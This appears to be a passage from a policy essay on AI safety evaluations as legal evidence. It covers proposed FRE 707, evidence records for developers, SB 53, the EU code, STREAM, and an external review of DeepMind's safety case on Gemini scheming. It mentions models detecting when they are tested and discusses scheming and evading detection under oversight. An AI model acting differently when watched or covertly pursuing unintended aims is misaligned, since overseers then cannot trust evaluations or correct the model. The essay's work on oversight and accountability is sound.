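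The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) decided in May not to advance proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 for now. It rewrote the rule to cover "a product of artificial intelligence" and to require, in all but exceptional circumstances, an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In June the committee above it sent the proposal back for more study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. The Advisory Committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching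 toward mothballing" the project.

If the revised draft became law, it would probably cover evaluations graded by AI, but only in limited circumstances. If a developer offered the grader's 1,000 verdicts through a technician who had only run the software, the draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the grader works, because deciding whether dosing advice is dangerous takes expertise. But most developers would call an expert anyway, in which case Rule 702 already applies. The draft would not cover the chatbot's replies to the injured user if she offered them only to show what it told her.

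The draft's note may be more useful than the rule. Under the note, judges would ask whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether its records allow someone to reproduce or audit the output, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to the system. Judges can already ask the same questions about a grader under Rule 702.

The legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin would instead expand the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). A developer would then need an exception to the hearsay rule to offer a grader's verdict of "safe" as true, as it does for its own system card. The user could still quote the chatbot's dangerous advice to prove that the chatbot gave it, because that use doesn't depend on whether the advice was correct.

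### Whether the science is too young

A sceptic could argue that courts and regulators should give AI evaluations no legal weight yet. Scores vary with choices that no standard controls, and the newest models are getting better at detecting tests. Legal recognition could also make weak methods look stronger than they are, and courts are slow to abandon a method once they have accepted it. American courts admitted expert testimony on bite marks for decades without good evidence that experts could match a bite to a person's teeth. Ray Krone spent ten years in prison in Arizona, some of them on death row, after an expert matched his teeth to marks on a murder victim. DNA evidence cleared him in 2002.

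The law often acts on imperfect evidence, and can do so fairly if someone states how imperfect it is. Fingerprint examiners, for example, used to claim that their method never failed. In 2016 a council of scientists advising President Obama reviewed the research and found one study in which examiners had made 6 false matches in 3,628 comparisons. It calculated an upper bound of 1 error in 306, using the same kind of arithmetic that applies to clean test conversations. The council wanted jurors to hear the error rates, but did not ask courts to stop using fingerprints. *Daubert* similarly relies on cross-examination and opposing evidence to challenge testimony that is "shaky but admissible". If courts excluded every evaluation, judges would also have to decide cases on advertisements and anecdotes, which are worse evidence.

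The reply is convincing where someone can estimate the error. For the result on page forty, the developer can calculate the sampling error and have doctors measure the grader's mistakes. An expert could then fairly tell a jury that the failure rate was probably below 1 per cent in long English conversations of the kind tested. The sceptic has the better argument about claims that a model will not attack outsiders or deceive its developer, because nobody yet knows how to calculate how much the results are distorted when a model recognises that it is being tested. An expert who gave a percentage for that would be in much the same position as the one who testified against Krone.

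Proving that something can happen takes much less science than proving that it will not. One authentic transcript proves that the chatbot can give dangerous dosing advice, even if the science of testing chatbots is immature, while the developer needs thousands of well-designed trials to show that it rarely does. But the injured user may need reliable statistics too. If she has to prove that careful testing would have revealed the danger before release, her expert will have to defend a test of his own, and the developer's lawyers can raise the same objections to it that she would have raised to the developer's tests.

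## Records that would let third parties hold a developer to its assessment

An expert can defend or attack a test only if the developer recorded how it ran the test. Many system cards leave out much of this information, because developers write them for general readers and under release deadlines. A clinic, a regulator or an injured user would get more from a separate record for each important claim, with a short public version and a fuller confidential one. A useful record would have eleven fields. No law requires all of them, but existing rules and standards cover many.

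### The claim and the test behind it

The record should open with the exact claim and the threshold that decides whether it holds. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a voluntary standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers and gives an invented example of a good threshold. On a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting, a score below 60 per cent, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill. A higher score would call for more tests. The developer registers the threshold with an outside body before running the test, so it cannot change the threshold after seeing the score.

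In practice, developers' risk thresholds are often vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve developers' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve got less than 25 per cent for defining how much risk the developer would accept. Many used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without giving any measurable condition.

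The developer should also identify the model version it tested and which safeguards were on. A test with the filters off shows what an attacker might get by defeating them, while one with them on shows what a clinic's patients would see. If the developer tested an earlier version than the one it released, it should estimate how far the two versions' abilities differ.

A developer needs to describe its test method in full because a small choice can hide a real change in ability. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, give an example from OpenAI's report on its model o3. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59 per cent on a virology test that asked them to pick one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which designed the test, later had both models identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent while o1 scored 35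 per cent. The first version had probably become too easy to separate them. SecureBio's recommended method came out after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have known about it, but people who read only the report would have missed the improvement.

Along with its method, the developer should record every prompt, answer and grade, including those from runs it abandoned. Otherwise it could run a test five times and report only the best result, and nobody could check the number of failures it reported.

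The uncertainty field should give the number of trials, the resulting bound on the failure rate, and the grader's measured error rate. It should also list doubts that nobody can yet quantify, such as whether the model recognised that it was being tested.

### What could change the conclusion

Every safety claim relies on assumptions. One might be that patients will use the chatbot only through an app with the medical filter on. A clinic that connects to the model another way needs to know that the claim no longer applies.

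The developer should then state what finding would overturn its conclusion. This is the most useful part of the record for a critic, and the part developers most conspicuously neglect. Reed and colleagues examined three reports from spring 2025, on o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found no concrete condition of this kind in any of them, though the reports were among the most detailed then available. Having to write a condition such as "five correct protocols out of fifty would change our conclusion" also makes a developer think about how close its model already is to meeting it.

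Some changes to a model should oblige the developer to assess it again. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy based mainly on the EU's code of practice, calls for a full reassessment when a model's capabilities, tendencies or configuration change materially. It also calls for one every six months for the developer's most capable models, with some exceptions. People could disagree about what "materially" means, so the record for a particular model should list the changes that require reassessment, such as further training, a new filter or access to the web. SB 53 largely leaves this decision to the developer, whose framework must explain how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the act also doesn't define the "material modification" that requires a developer to republish its framework.

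### Who answers for the record and how it survives

The company should write the record, and a senior officer with the power to stop the release should sign it. Chief executives of listed American companies have had to certify their financial reports since 2002, partly so that they cannot later deny responsibility for the accounts. Only four of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored mentioned anything like an executive risk officer, and it was often unclear who made the final decision or held a veto.

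The developer must store the record so that outsiders can tell when it was written and whether anyone has altered it. One easy way is to use a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single digit in the file produces a different code. If the developer gives the hash to an outside body on release day, it cannot later change 30 failures to 3 without detection, and the outside body learns nothing about the contents. The hash doesn't prove that the original file was true or complete. American rules for electronic records in drug research already require time-stamped logs of who created, changed or deleted an entry.

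*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a registry that would hold verified safety cases and let oversight bodies trace changes between versions. A registry would also protect the records if a developer went out of business.

A redaction log should list what the developer removed from the public version, why, who approved each removal, and which outsiders have seen the full text. The last item matters most to a reader deciding whether to trust the rest.

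Finally, the record should include dissenting views and the replies to them. The night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers at the company that made its boosters argued against launching in the cold. The presidential commission on the accident found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about the engineers' opposition. If a safety researcher thinks 1,000 conversations were too few, the responsible officer should read the objection and the reason for overruling it before signing. The researcher's name can stay confidential.

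### What SB 53, the EU code and STREAM require

The table compares these fields with California's act, the safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), and STREAM. "Gap" means the document has no specific requirement for that field.

| Field | SB 53 | EU code | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and threshold | Partial: thresholds in the framework, summary of results in the report | Yes: risk tiers and acceptance criteria, with reasons | Yes: scores that would rule a capability in or out |
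| Version and safeguards | Partial: a report for each new or substantially modified model | Yes | Yes |
| Method and raw results | Gap: summaries only | Partial: the method, and at least five random samples from each evaluation | Partial: a detailed method and one example question |
| Uncertainty | Gap | Partial: a safety margin | Yes: a statistical range and the number of runs |
| Assumptions | Gap | Yes: how people will use the model | Partial: the limits of each test |
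| What would overturn the conclusion | Gap | Yes: foreseeable conditions | Yes |
| Accountable signatory | Gap | Partial: who is responsible for which risks | Gap |
| Dated, tamper-evident storage | Partial: redacted information kept for five years | Partial: version numbers and dates for frameworks | Gap |
| Log of redactions | Yes: the nature of each redaction and the reason | Partial: the AI Office sees the framework unredacted | Partial: an outside body vouches for withheld details |
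| Dissent and replies | Gap | Gap | Partial: notable disagreements |
| Triggers for reassessment | Partial: the developer sets its own criteria | Yes: material changes, and usually every six months | Gap |

SB 53 is the only statute of the three, but it has the most gaps. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier draft would have required developers to disclose when a model exceeded a capability threshold and document what they did about it. The final act requires a summary of the assessment and its results.

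The EU code comes closest to requiring the full record, but most of what it requires goes to the AI Office, not the public. STREAM is the most demanding about tests, with 28 criteria developed in consultation with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. But it is voluntary and so far covers only one kind of chemical and biological test. A developer that followed all three would still not have to keep a tamper-evident file of its raw results or answer its own dissenters in writing. None of the three would normally require a record for the clinic's question about dosing.

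Developers could close many of the gaps by copying one another. Of the 23 STREAM criteria that Reed and colleagues compared, 16 were met at least in part by one or more of the three reports, but no single report came close to that for any one test. Only Gemini's report gave labelled confidence intervals for the virology test, but it omitted the human expert scores that the other two gave. Its readers learned only that the model was better than earlier Geminis. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores for all six of Gemini's tests, the model beat the experts on three and was plausibly level with them on the rest, though the virology comparison is rough because the experts had taken the harder version. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the comparison shows what developers chose to report without a checklist.

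### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm inside Google by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model under ordinary oversight would need two things to do such harm: the ability to avoid detection as well as the best humans can, and some understanding of its own situation. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini did not have both.

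Six people with backgrounds in safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning reviewed DeepMind's safety case, each working about one day a week for three months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) reports that DeepMind clarified its main claim for them at the start and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers worked from published material, much as a customer or a litigant's expert would before discovery.

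The reviewers thought DeepMind's published case was unusually clear by the industry's standards, but they could not establish several basic facts about it. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers used their own definition: more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They could not tell whether "the model" included the tools, memory and guardrails around it. "Internal deployment" might have meant a few research teams or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Gmail and Android. The case also lacked a log of identified hazards, an analysis of how critical the system was, and a statement of which later changes would invalidate the argument.

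The reviewers could still challenge the reasoning. DeepMind had assumed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding it. The reviewers cited two counterexamples: CrowdStrike's faulty software update in 2024, which crashed 8.5 million computers, and a faulty software release that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both incidents were accidents in which nobody had hidden anything, so they do not show that a deliberate saboteur would succeed. But they do show that ordinary controls can let a very damaging change through, which is enough to put the assumption in doubt.

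DeepMind had run eleven tests of situational awareness, but the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests because most of the eleven measured the same ability. They concluded that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini did poorly on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use.

Some of this criticism may be too harsh. The reviewers could not find out whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had meant it as exploratory research, and they judged the case by the standard for a release decision. DeepMind may also have had the missing documents but not published them. The review is therefore better evidence about what outsiders could check than about whether Gemini was safe.

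The reviewers recommend that developers tell outsiders which decision a safety case supports, which version and setting it covers, which parts are weakest, what evidence would overturn it and what changes would void it. They also want developers to supply the hazard log and enough detail about human oversight for someone to judge whether it would work. If some evidence must stay secret, the developer should say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers where possible. The reviewers also recommend naming the organisation as the author, because researchers find it harder to accept criticism of a document that carries their own names.

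The reviewers add that with closer contact they could have sent the case back early and asked for the missing information, instead of spending weeks reconstructing it. That time matters because the review took about four months of one person's full-time work and covered only a single round of criticism.

### Safety manuals for companies that build on a model

If the clinic in the running example built its own assistant on the developer's model, it would want to reuse the developer's safety case, as a carmaker relies on a supplier's evidence about brakes. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried reusing DeepMind's safety case in a twelve-week role-play, described in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026).

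Their invented company, RobotCorp, makes robots that work beside people in factories and laboratories, and wants to use a Gemini 2.5 coding agent to write the robots' software. The team found it could make only limited use of DeepMind's case because the case covered use inside Google and relied on Google's oversight of its staff, and "a customer acquires the AI, not the oversight environment". The case addressed only severe harm, whereas RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. It also left known objections unanswered.

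The first reason is the most persuasive. The second depends partly on the reviewers' own $1 billion definition, and the third comes largely from their review, which had the same lead author. DeepMind had also never offered its case to customers. Still, any customer would face the problem of borrowed oversight, however well DeepMind had written the case.

RobotCorp had to design its own controls. Instead of approving the agent for general use, the team restricted it to product developers and planned to monitor the code it produced. The team also replaced the decision to deploy with a decision on whether to invest in more controls and evidence. Under its plan, if the agent moved to a newer Gemini version, it would lose the right to add code until RobotCorp had checked that version.

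Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend a remedy from industrial safety. A company that sells a pressure sensor for a chemical plant does not know which plant it will go into. Under the international standard IEC 61508, it supplies a safety manual that explains how the sensor can fail, how often, and under what conditions the figures hold. The plant's engineers use those figures in their own safety case. Carmakers' suppliers state similar "assumptions of use" under ISO 26262, and railway suppliers state "application conditions" under EN 50129.

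An AI developer's version would have three parts. The first would list the conditions under which the safety claim holds and what the customer must do to meet them. The second would describe the known ways the model fails or can be successfully attacked. The third would give test results for an identified version and configuration, in a form the customer could use in its own calculations. The clinic might learn that the dosing results apply only to English conversations of fewer than twenty messages with the medical filter on. It could then end conversations before the twentieth message or test longer ones itself.

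The EU code's transparency chapter already commits signatories to give relevant information to companies that build on their models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. That commitment falls well short of a safety manual with failure rates. A manual would also need to include a promise to notify companies before the model changes, because suppliers may update a model without telling the companies that depend on it, as Lee and colleagues observe.

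The analogy with a sensor is limited because engineers can measure how a sensor wears out, while a chatbot's failures depend on what people type. Its manual could therefore give figures only for the conditions tested. A developer could also misuse the list of conditions by advertising the model for health care and then writing "not for use in medical decisions" in the manual, which would shift the blame to the clinic. A customer using the model as advertised should realistically be able to meet the conditions.

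### Rewriting "the model reliably refuses dangerous requests"

This sentence could appear in almost any system card. It does not identify the model version, the requests or what counts as a refusal, and "reliably" could mean nine times in ten or 9,999 in 10,000. A developer that had done a modest test could replace it with this:

> From 3 to 7 May 2027 we sent version 4.2 of the chatbot, with its medical filter on, 300 requests chosen at random from 6,000 that hospital pharmacists had written in English. Each request asked, in a single message, for a dose above the maximum on a medicine's official label. Two other pharmacists graded every answer. An answer failed if either of them judged that it recommended such a dose, and no answer failed. With 95 per cent confidence, the failure rate for requests from this set of 6,000 is below 1 per cent.

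The last sentence uses the bound for 300 trials without a failure. It is a much weaker claim than "reliably", and it covers only the pharmacists' requests, which may be more clearly worded than what patients type. But someone can now check it by sending version 4.2 another 300 requests from the same set.

The developer can work out in advance what the new results would mean. If one answer failed, the bound for the combined 600 requests would be about 0.8 per cent, and the claim would stand. Two failures would raise the bound to just over 1 per cent. The true rate might still be below 1 per cent, but the developer could no longer say so with 95 per cent confidence and should correct the figure. Seven failures would be good evidence that the claim was false, because a chatbot with a true failure rate of exactly 1 per cent would fail seven or more times in only about 3 per cent of such tests.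 The record could therefore commit the developer to correcting the claim after two failures and withdrawing it after seven.

A clinic could use the new wording before it signed a contract. If it expected 2,000 such requests a year, the test could not rule out nearly 20 dangerous answers in that year, so the clinic might ask for a test of 3,000 requests or have a pharmacist check the replies. It could write the claim into its contract, with the right to repeat the test after each update and to leave without penalty after seven failures. It would also notice that the developer had promised nothing about long conversations.

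A consumer-protection regulator could demand the 300 answers and their grades, and compare the file's hash with the one the developer lodged in May. It could also ask for every other run of the same test. If the developer had run the test three times and published only the run without failures, each sentence in the new wording might be literally true, but the claim as a whole would be misleading. With the old wording, the regulator would first have had to argue about what "reliably" meant.

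The injured user would gain less than the clinic. The chatbot gave her its bad advice in a long conversation, so her transcript would not contradict a claim about single messages. Even if she had sent a single message, one failure would be consistent with a failure rate below 1 per cent. But her lawyer could ask the officer who signed the record why the developer had tested only single messages when it knew that patients held long conversations. The lawyer could also point out that the developer released the chatbot to millions of people knowing that its test could not rule out a failure rate of one in a hundred. The user would be worse off in one respect, because the developer could show the jury that it had stated the limits of its test openly.

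### Lawsuits, secrets and box-ticking

Detailed, signed records carry some legal risk, and a developer's lawyers may object to them. Precise claims attract litigation, as investors' suits over AI have shown, and an opponent could use a signed record to decide which documents to request. But an opponent can usually obtain ordinary test logs in discovery anyway. A developer that ran a decent test is better off with an orderly record made at the time than with employees trying to remember, three years later, why they chose 300 requests. It will also find a narrow claim easier to defend than one that uses the word "reliably".

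The objection is stronger for the field that records dissent, because managers might discourage staff from writing down warnings that a jury could later see. A legal privilege like the one for hospitals' analyses of their own errors would reduce that risk. The privilege would keep some valuable evidence from litigants, but without it the warnings might never be written down.

Secrecy is a more manageable problem, because the public does not have to see the whole record. McCaslin and colleagues print a sample question about modifying a pathogen, with the organism's name, the genes and the laboratory steps blacked out. Readers can still see what kind of task it is and how much detail the answer needed. If a developer must withhold information entirely, STREAM lets it show that information to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish the body's statement about it. This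 works well for one withheld prompt. If the whole argument depends on secret evidence, readers are relying on the independent body's judgement instead of checking the developer's, so they need to know what that body saw and how long it spent on its review.

Box-ticking is the hardest danger to remove. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that destroyed it, largely because the people preparing the case assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway. AI makes such paperwork easier to produce. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warn that AI-written safety documents can look coherent even when nobody at the company understands them. They propose that the person making the decision explain the argument, list any gaps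 in their understanding and say whether those gaps matter. They have devised tests of that understanding but have not yet tried them.

STREAM uses narrow questions to try to prevent superficial answers. For example, it asks whether a report gives the question-writers' experience in the field, rather than whether it describes how the developer made the test. This makes vague answers harder to give, but STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for describing a useless test well. McCaslin and colleagues say that nobody should use the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe.

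Someone outside the company has to check some of the records against the models. A regulator with a small staff could choose five claims at random each year, without warning, and repeat the tests behind them. Developers would not know which claims it would pick, so they would have a reason to make every record accurate.
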